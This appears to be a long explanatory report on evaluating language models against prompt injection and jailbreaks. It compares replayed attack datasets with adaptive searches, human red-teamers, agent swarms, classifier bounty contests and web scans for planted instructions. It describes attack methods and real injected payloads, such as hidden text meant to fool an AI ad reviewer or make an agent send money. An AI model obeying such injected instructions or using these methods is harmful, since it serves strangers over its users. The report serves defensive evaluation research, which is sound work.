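Anthropic also uses saved attacks in its browser test. Its testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then ran them on newer models, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). In 20 of those 29, a safety filter had passed the session to Opus 4.8, which handled 11% of all attempts. The success rate was therefore roughly 17% when Opus 4.8 took over and about 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the session. The attacks may work better on Opus 4.8 because it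 is closely related to Opus 4.7, or Opus 4.8 may be less robust in general.

OpenAI has relied more on its own tests. VentureBeat, a news site, reports that it tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors, which link the model to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6. This figure can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on the enlarged Gray Swan set, because the attacks and tasks were different. The two companies also counted attempts differently. OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts, while the rate for Opus 5 was 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% with 15 allowed.

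Google said Gemini 3 improved on earlier models but didn't give absolute attack success rates, according to VentureBeat. Readers therefore can't compare its results with other developers' figures. Gray Swan's benchmark helps with comparisons because it runs the same attacks on models from several companies, though Anthropic notes that the other companies' public services may include extra safeguards.

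Replay scores would be easier to judge if the developer stated when people wrote the attacks, which models they wrote them against, and whether it had access to any of the attacks before it finished training the new model. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training the model.

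## Comparing a dataset score with live attackers

Replaying saved attacks can't show how many weaknesses they missed. A tester can find out by having someone write new attacks while keeping the system, the goals and the judge the same. Suppose last year's saved messages get the film studio's chatbot to reveal the endings of 2 films out of 50. If people who spend a week on the same chatbot get 30, the saved messages missed most of the endings that attackers could get.

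Live attackers can be programs or people. In a search, a program keeps a pool of candidate attacks, has a language model rewrite the promising ones, and tries the new versions on the system. In reinforcement learning, training updates the attacker model's weights after each round, making it more likely to write the kind of text that worked. Human attackers read the system's replies and think of a different attack to try.

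Saved attacks usually get one try per goal while live attackers get many, so part of the gap may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, a US government centre formerly called the AI Safety Institute, attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at the same attack.

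CAISI's main comparison, published in January 2025, largely avoids this problem. Its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then scored them on other tasks. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The testers had not tuned the new attacks to the scored tasks, so they had probably learned something general about how to mislead this model. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. A real attacker could likewise develop attacks on their own agent before using them on somebody else's.

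### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested 12 defences in October 2025, and most failed more than 90% of the time under adaptive attack. One was MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but an adaptive search for attacks raised it to 96%.

The table shows more of these pairs, for two models that were current at the time. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard message, and the search used up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action. The last four rows are detectors.

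| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

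On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, even with no defence, so it couldn't show which defences help. Search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. The 81% rate, against ProtectAI, was six points higher than with no defence, but that doesn't show that the detector helped the attacker. The rate excludes tasks that became impossible because ProtectAI deleted the secret the attacker wanted, and with 80 scenarios or fewer, a six-point gap could easily be chance.

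The static scores did better at ranking the defences on Gemini, where 22 of the 28 pairs of rows were in the same order under both attacks. This didn't hold on a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. PIGuard did best there under both attacks, but among the other seven rows, nine pairs were in the same order and nine in the opposite order, which is no better than chance. On both models, the static scores greatly overstated how much protection the defences gave.

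PIGuard was relatively successful, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% with no defence to 39%. A comparison of defences under live attack should include this completion rate.

Attackers also adapt to the judge. In one experiment, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo the phrase but barely tested the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. An adaptive attack will tend to find a fault in the judge if exploiting it is easier than beating the defence, whereas a static attack can exploit one only by accident.

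*The Attacker Moves Second* left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injections are bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit fewer tasks, though, since an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do can't plan everything in advance.

### People and programs as attackers

In 2024, people seemed to be much better attackers than programs. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers try to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, using 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people worked on each request, and each person had 30 minutes.

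| Defence | People | Best of six automated attacks | All six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The study's headline result, that people succeeded more than 70% of the time where automated attacks had single-digit success rates, holds for LAT and CYGNET but not for RR or DERTA. People succeeded less often than that against RR, and automated attacks had a much higher success rate against DERTA. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, so they aren't directly comparable with the human results.

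People also had the advantage of being able to hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed in a single message. A program that could converse might have closed some of the gap. The study is better evidence that single-message tests miss many weaknesses than that programs are poor attackers, and Li and colleagues urge caution about comparing the two sets of rates.

*The Attacker Moves Second* has a closer comparison, because people and the search both had to plant text in the same AgentDojo scenarios. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The researchers still call the comparison difficult, for several reasons:

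- As in other contests, skill and effort varied widely between people and between scenarios.
- A query costs a person far more time than it costs a program, so equal numbers of queries don't mean equal effort.
- Hundreds of people could try a scenario, while the search had one run with no restarts.

The last of these could account for the whole gap. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of solving a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. With a search that succeeds 69% of the time, at least one of four independent runs would succeed about as often. In practice, though, if one run fails on a scenario, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

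The results for individuals are much closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

This helps to explain why another study found that automation did better. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site where people attack language models to find hidden strings. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates count each person separately, so having many people try the same challenge does not raise the manual rate.

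"Automated" also means something different on Crucible, where a person chose or wrote the program in all 347 automated sessions and also worked by hand in 187 of them. The users who automated were probably keener and more skilled than average, whereas the manual group includes everyone who typed a few messages and left. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, partly because Mulla and colleagues used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated.

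The two studies are compatible, since a large crowd can beat one run of a program, and people who use a program can beat those who don't. The best test for the studio would probably be to have people look for promising ideas and then use a program to try many variations of each, as Mulla and colleagues recommend.

### What newer tests find

The gap between static and adaptive attacks persists in tests from 2026, but its size depends on what the attacker knows. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less help than earlier studies had. The attacker learned only how often each text succeeded, didn't know which defence it faced, and had to find one text that worked for several user requests. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences kept the success rate of static attacks near zero, and the adaptive attacker raised that rate against four of them. Against PIGuard, it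 rose from 0% to 28.0%.

The fifth defence, Progent, limits which tools the agent may use, so it doesn't have to detect the attack. Other evidence suggests such designs aren't always safe. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study in which attackers with access to the system's internals succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work much better when the user leaves the action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever an email says. If all the user requests in an attack set spell out what to do, the measured attack success rate will probably be too low for an agent whose users are vaguer.

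Adaptive attacks also succeed more often than static ones on small models. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the most successful static attack on each defence had an average attack success rate of 21.7% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found one simple defence that held against an agent that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. The agent tried to extract secrets from nine defended setups, and every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for secrets such as passwords, which a program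 can look for. It would be harder to write such a filter for a film's ending, because the chatbot could reveal it in many different words.

The strongest recent attacker is a group of agents that share notes. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agents in eight teams on 100 scenarios, with a combined limit of 320 tries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was both the attacker and the target, the attack succeeded in 34% of scenarios. By comparison, saved attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

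These two figures are less directly comparable than MetaSecAlign's 2% and 96% because they come from different scenarios. The researchers also turned off the defences that surround Gemini in Google's products. The attacker's goals were harmless, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. A model might comply with such a request and still refuse to send money to a stranger.

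A smaller test suggests that these differences matter a lot. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the group of agents succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of the harmless scenarios within 150 tries. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's defences on and only 25 tries, it succeeded in 6, compared with 2 for an existing automated attack. Kurakin and colleagues show that Gemini 4 Argon still follows injected instructions under enough pressure, but the 34% is a poor estimate of how often an attacker could get the finished product to do harm.

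It also doesn't show that programs have overtaken people at attacking models, because the figure below 1% comes from replaying old human attacks, not from people writing new ones against Gemini 4 Argon.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one defence against both generated attacks and attacks from the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A language model generates the detectors' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden topics.

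For the generated test, the researchers combined known jailbreak methods, methods of their own and changes to the text such as translation, and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. They dropped prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the remaining 10,000 prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The researchers had chosen the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in this dataset, within limits on false alarms, so the 4.4% may slightly understate how often attacks succeed.

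Sharma and colleagues also checked for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of the questions. No single change to the text worked on all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers protect against universal jailbreaks too.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week in February 2025. Participants tried to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

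The generated test correctly showed that the classifiers make jailbreaks much harder, but it couldn't show how likely a universal jailbreak was. If a given attack had an independent 4.4% chance of working on each question, it would have about a 1 in 70 billion chance of working on all eight. But real successes aren't independent, because someone who finds a trick that works on one question will improve it and try it on the rest.

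An earlier contest, which is easy to confuse with this one, had a more reassuring result. 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and nobody got it to answer all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was hardly usable. Many of the best attacks also exploited the grading, for example by eliciting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right terms.

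The saved messages from that contest would have been an easier test than the contest itself. When the researchers replayed a tenth of them on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded. Contestants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, so the answer was no longer harmful enough to count.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). They first tested the previous generation further and found four more attacks that could get it to answer every question in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They then had people attack three new designs. In the table, a "high-risk" attack gets that much detail on more than five of the eight questions.

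| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but it also had the fewest attempts. At the previous generation's rate, we would expect 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement is probably real, but these numbers alone don't establish it.

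Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Whether live testers find a jailbreak therefore depends on who they are and what tools they have, much as a dataset score depends on which attacks the dataset contains. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists.

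Cunningham and colleagues made sensible use of saved attacks. They compared many classifier designs on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, because live attackers would have made the comparison far too slow, and kept the live test for complete systems.

### Is an unlimited attacker the right standard?

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, knowledge of how the defence works. It aims to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes, so it would count a defence as insecure even if breaking it took a day on a cluster of processors.

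Many systems will never face such an attacker. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV gets one try and sees no scores. A fan who wants to know how a film ends will probably give up after ten minutes. A cheap detector that stops both of them is useful, even if a laboratory could beat it in an afternoon. *The Attacker Moves Second* partly agrees, saying that detectors can have practical value against unsophisticated attacks. Ma and colleagues go further and argue for testing with a limited attacker, partly because this is more realistic and other researchers can afford to repeat the test.

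The objection is weaker for these results because the search rarely needed its full budget. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. Many people could make that many queries. The feedback is less realistic, because against detectors the search used the detector's confidence score after each try, which few products would show to a stranger.

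An attack's success rate also depends on what the attacker knows about the defense. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with a full one. Keeping MELON's design secret would have helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

The main reply to the objection is that a static score limits vulnerability only from below. Let D be the attacks in a dataset, and A all the attacks that an attacker could write or copy, including those in D. Any goal that an attack in D can achieve is also one that an attack in A can achieve, so

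share of goals achievable with D ≤ share of goals achievable with A.

If the judge's verdicts are correct, a score of 2% means that a capable attacker can achieve at least 2% of the goals. The score gives no upper limit, so the true figure could be 3% or 96%.

A live test also gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, although usually a higher one. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon and succeeded in no more than about 1% of scenarios within 150 tries. A tester who had stopped there would have thought the model almost immune. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the rate was 13%.

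This inequality describes what an attacker could do, but the studio may care more about what its users will do. Skilled attacks in a dataset can succeed more often than attacks by the studio's users ever would. So the objection is right about how to estimate everyday losses, though the reply is still right about claims that a system is secure. A company whose agent can move money should worry about the best attacker it is likely to attract, since one successful attack may be enough to cause a serious loss.

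Testers can serve both purposes by recording how the attack success rate rises with the number of tries. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. If the studio blocks an account after 20 suspicious messages, it can use the rate after 20 tries, as long as attackers can't open another account or practise on a similar chatbot.

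## Comparing test attacks with those recorded in deployment

Live testing shows what a capable attacker could do to a system, but not what its actual attackers do. The film studio could find that out from its chatbot's logs by checking how many users tried to get an ending, how they asked and how often they succeeded. A tester without logs has to rely on records that others have published, and every kind of record misses some attacks.

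### Where the records come from

Chat logs are the most direct record of attacks in deployment. WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, includes both ordinary and hostile requests, so researchers can measure how common each is in it. But someone planning a serious crime would probably avoid a service that publishes its users' conversations.

Jailbreaks gathered from forums have a different bias. People post prompts that worked or seemed clever, so failures are missing, and anyone with a valuable jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret. Developers' misuse reports and incident disclosures cover only attacks that somebody noticed and decided to publish. These sources help show what serious attackers want, but not what share of attacks succeed.

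Bug bounties collect the kinds of attack that the developer pays for. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five questions in a biology set. Applicants needed relevant experience, and only attacks on the model in the Codex desktop app qualified. The resulting attacks will resemble those from an expert competition more than those in everyday use.

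The largest published counts come from scans of web pages for planted instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google published a similar scan in April 2026. The security firms Palo Alto Networks (through its research team, Unit 42) and Forcepoint (in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*) have reported what their own monitoring found.

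| Scan | What it covered | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected devices | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Categories and a trend, but no total |
| Unit 42 | The firm's own monitoring data | 12 cases, and percentages without a total |
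| Forcepoint | The firm's own monitoring data | 10 verified cases |

Planted instructions are still rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000 of the addresses they searched.

### What the planted instructions try to do

Few of the instructions aim at theft. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by goal, with some counted under more than one.

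| Goal | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal information | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

Many of the people who wrote the attacks recorded in deployment are website owners protecting their own pages, so "attacker" is a harsh word for them. An agent that obeys them still puts a stranger's instructions above its user's, so these attacks are relevant to robustness, but they are much less useful for estimating how much harm to expect.

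Google found a similar mix of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at theft or destruction mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

Unit 42's findings are more worrying. Irrelevant output was still the most common goal, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the attacks were meant to destroy data. One page contained instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Another, a scam advert, contained 24 hidden injections meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed reviewer. A security firm's monitoring may pick up more malicious pages than a general archive does.

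Most of the text is copied. The 15,387 instructions come from 363 templates, and 54 of those templates account for 95% of the instructions. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 sites. Another appeared on 1,463 pages but only two sites, so its page count mostly reflects the choices of one or two site owners.

People who put injections on web pages also seem to know little about their targets. Of the 7,887 instructions in page headers (data that a server sends along with a page), only 38 were in a field named after a particular company or product. Many injections stay up for a long time. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. But leaving text on a page takes no effort, whereas contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made an average of 585 attempts each.

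### How often the planted instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing one of the instructions. Each model saw every page in four formats, and the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed ones.

Compliance depended heavily on the format in which models received the page. Small models complied 8.0% of the time when they received only the plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Rates were lower for formats that keep the page's code, but some of those runs failed, which doesn't show that the model resisted the attack. When models received the whole server response, 25.8% of runs ended in an error because the page was too long.

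These are among the few success rates for attacks that people really planted, and they suggest that most such attacks are weak. However, the models only had to write a summary, so the test doesn't show what an agent with access to email or a bank account would have done.

### The scans find what they look for

Of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, about 99% openly try to replace the model's task. This is limited evidence that real attackers use blunt commands, because the search phrases were mostly blunt commands too, many of them from research papers and benchmarks. The search would probably have missed a planted message like the one in LLMail-Inject from a stressed colleague offering pizza. Google and Forcepoint also searched for stock phrases. Recorded attacks therefore resemble published templates partly because of how researchers searched for them.

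A scan could avoid this by having a language model read random pages without a phrase filter. But injections of the known kind appear on only one page in 124,000, so a sample of a million pages would contain about eight. Khodayari and colleagues filtered by phrase because running a model over the whole collection would have cost too much.

A scan of the public web can also miss some attacks. The scan found only 48 instructions promoting a job candidate, but applicants usually send their CVs to employers rather than publish them. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a site can show an injection to AI agents while serving the archive a page without it.

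The scans also differ in what share of the instructions people could see. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% were invisible, whereas Unit 42 classified 37.8% as visible plain text. One reason may be that half of the instructions in the first scan were in page headers, which browsers don't display. A tester can't rely on either scan's proportions for a realistic mix of attacks.

### How the three sources compare with the record

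The last column of this table describes only instructions planted on web pages, because nobody has published a comparable count for jailbreaks.

| | Framework probes | Curated sets | Competition attacks | Planted on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | General failures, such as toxic text or a broken rule | Harmful answers or actions, chosen to cover certain topics | Set by the organiser, often because they are easy to check | Mostly disruption and keeping AI out, rarely theft |
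| Skill | Mostly published tricks | From plain requests to optimised strings | From beginners to experts | Mostly low |
| Persistence | Usually a fixed list | None, unless the tester adds it | Often hundreds of attempts per person | One text, often in place for a year |
| Knowledge of the target | Usually none | Usually none | Often the exact goal, live feedback and sometimes the defence | Apparently little |
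| Copying | Many prompts from a few templates | Heavy in AdvBench, lighter in HarmBench | Contestants copy winning attacks | 54 templates make up 95% |

Framework probes are closest in style to the planted instructions, since both are mostly blunt, reused templates that weren't written for a particular model. Their goals are less similar. For example, a probe might try to make a chatbot play a character without rules, while a site owner might plant an instruction to keep AI systems from copying a page.

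Attacks in curated sets for agents have goals that matter more than those of attacks found on most web pages. AgentDojo's attacks try to move money or steal data, which attacks on real pages rarely do. The rare attempt to move money is what matters to a bank, so if a test set exactly matched the attacks recorded in deployment, nearly all of it would test for problems the bank doesn't care about.

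### The same models on attacks of different origin

Another way to compare sources is to test the same models on prompts from each. OpenAI (2024) did this in its December system card for the model o1. In the table, 1 is the best possible score. The first row uses jailbreaks that OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic, and the last uses the WildChat conversations that an automated filter rated most toxic. The WildChat conversations are real, but they aren't necessarily jailbreaks.

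| Source of the prompts | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Public jailbreaks added to OpenAI's own requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human testers | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Toxic WildChat conversations | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.979 |

GPT-4o ranks last on every source where the models' scores differ, but the order of the other three varies. o1 ranks behind o1-preview and o1-mini on both the human testers' jailbreaks and StrongREJECT, but first on WildChat. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, though o1's deficit of 0.11 on StrongREJECT is less likely to be.

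The StrongREJECT scores are low partly because they count only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each request. By contrast, every model resisted nearly all of the jailbreaks from ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI had already identified these jailbreaks, so it may have trained its models against them. A set of real attacks can therefore be out of date by the time anyone tests with it.

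The card for o3-mini, which OpenAI (2025) published eight weeks later, added success rates from live attackers on Gray Swan's platform.

| Model | ChatGPT traffic | Human testers | StrongREJECT | Live attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 4.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 3.7% |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 3.6% |

StrongREJECT ranks these three models in the same order as the live attacks did, but it greatly exaggerates the difference between GPT-4o and the other two. GPT-4o's score is about half of theirs, yet live attackers succeeded against it only slightly more often.

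The live result for o1 was 1.9%, about half the rate for o1-mini, although o1 had done worse than o1-mini on StrongREJECT in December. This comparison is rough because OpenAI used updated versions of its older models in the second card. GPT-4o's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.22 to 0.37 between the two cards, and o1-mini's fell from 0.83 to 0.72. The set of human jailbreaks also seems to have changed, and the live attackers faced a slightly earlier version of o3-mini. The two cards show that different attack sources can rank models differently, but they cover too few models to establish which source is usually right.

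### Current system cards

OpenAI's later system cards separate the sources less clearly. The jailbreak section of the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists only human testers' jailbreaks and StrongREJECT. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI has since replaced StrongREJECT with conversations in which the attacker adapts.

The nearest current equivalent is in the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI reports indirect injections from two sources.

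| Source of the injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's contest attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra is more robust to both sets of attacks, but the attack success rate is 18 times lower for the automated attacks and only three times lower for the contest attacks. The number of attempts probably explains little of this difference. If attempts were independent, allowing 15 of them would reduce the 18-fold improvement only to 14-fold. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker, so the automated test is closer to its training. The contest attacks are better evidence of how far the improvement generalises.

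Neither row uses attacks from real traffic. The same card has a separate set of difficult production conversations, but OpenAI built that set around cases its existing models had handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

According to the GPT-5.5 card, 17.8% of the model's replies to difficult production prompts about harassment were unsafe. OpenAI also reran a representative sample of recent conversations and estimated that about 0.056% of all turns would contain a reply that potentially broke its harassment policy. The first figure is over 300 times the second, mainly because most conversations have nothing to do with harassment. Neither figure is an attack success rate (ASR), since many of these users weren't trying to get around a refusal.

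### Whether benchmark scores predict success rates in use

No published study seems to compare models' attack success rates on a benchmark with how often real attacks on those models succeed. The closest is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, which predicts misbehaviour in general.

One method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave after release takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write its own. The predicted rate of a problem is the share of these new replies that show it. On a log scale, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates seen after release. That is strong, but a correlation on a log scale can be this high even when each prediction is off by a factor of two, as long as the predictions separate rare problems from common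 ones.

The simulation was most useful for predicting large changes. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, more often than a test with deliberately challenging prompts. It also estimated the new rate more accurately than the challenging prompts in all four categories where the researchers could compare them. For behaviours that changed less, its estimates were better than those from the challenging prompts in only two of five categories, and assuming that nothing would change was usually more accurate.

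These results suggest that a random sample of real traffic predicts everyday behaviour better than a collection of hard cases does. They don't show that this is also true of attacks. The simulation replays fixed user messages, so it leaves out any rewording a user would have tried after a refusal.

Most outsiders can't use the method with a company's private logs, so OpenAI tried it with WildChat, an old public log. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with failure rates in OpenAI's own deployment, which suggests that such a log can show roughly which failures are common.

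A study of attacks would be harder, partly because successful attacks may be less likely to be recorded. Suppose the studio's chatbot faces 1,000 attacks and 100 succeed. If monitoring detects 80% of the failed attacks but only 30% of the successful ones, the studio will record 720 failures and 30 successes, a success rate of 4% instead of 10%. Judging a random sample of all conversations would avoid this problem, but the sample would have to be very large if attacks are rare.

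Attackers also choose their targets. If casual attackers give up on a robust chatbot and only experts persist, the recorded attack success rate can be higher for that chatbot than for a weaker one, as with the beginners and experts in the contest example. The benchmark's ranking would then seem wrong even if it had measured robustness correctly.

Finally, the study would need logs from many models, and most logs are private. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark and deployment results would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the benchmark could predict deployment results very well or not at all.

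### Everyday traffic and determined attackers

The source that best matches everyday attacks may not be the best one for predicting what a determined attacker will do. For an agent that reads public web pages, static templates from either a framework or a curated set best match everyday attacks, on the evidence so far. The planted instructions researchers have found are mostly blunt, copied and written with little knowledge of the target. For a chatbot, its own logs are a better guide than any of the three sources, because the web scans don't cover what its users type.

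Competition attacks are a better guide to what a determined attacker would do, because contestants also adapt to their target. Deployment records may contain very few such attackers, but a system with something worth stealing still has to withstand them.

The mix of attacks seen in deployment may also change. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, although the increase is hard to interpret without a total. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents' growing abilities make them more worth hijacking and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs. The scam advert that Unit 42 found may be an early example. Its author had a financial reason to get past the AI reviewer and tried 24 injections on one page.

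## Running several sources under the same rules and reporting the result

No single source covers both casual and determined attackers, so a tester will often need several. The published scores for these sources can't be compared directly, because each source has its own judge, number of attempts and stopping rule.

AgentDojo allows one attempt and uses a program as the judge, while garak collects five replies and often relies on keywords. Contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could keep trying, and 32 of its 41 scenarios had two judges: a program that looked for the harmful action and an LLM that scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion, a threshold that Dziemian and colleagues took from earlier contests and did not tune on their own data.

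### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). First, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Comparing one reply with the best of 392 fails this condition, much as it would be a mistake to compare three-year survival on the usual treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Second, each rate must be an accurate estimate. Running more attacks makes a rate more precise but doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

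To check the first condition, a tester has to write down what counts as success, which goals matter and what the attacker can do. For the film studio, success might mean revealing an unreleased ending, the goals might be the 50 films due next year, and the attacker might be a fan with 20 messages. A success rate measured with 500 messages per film wouldn't show how often that fan would succeed. A tester who only wants to find failures and fix them can skip this step.

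### Attempts and stopping rules

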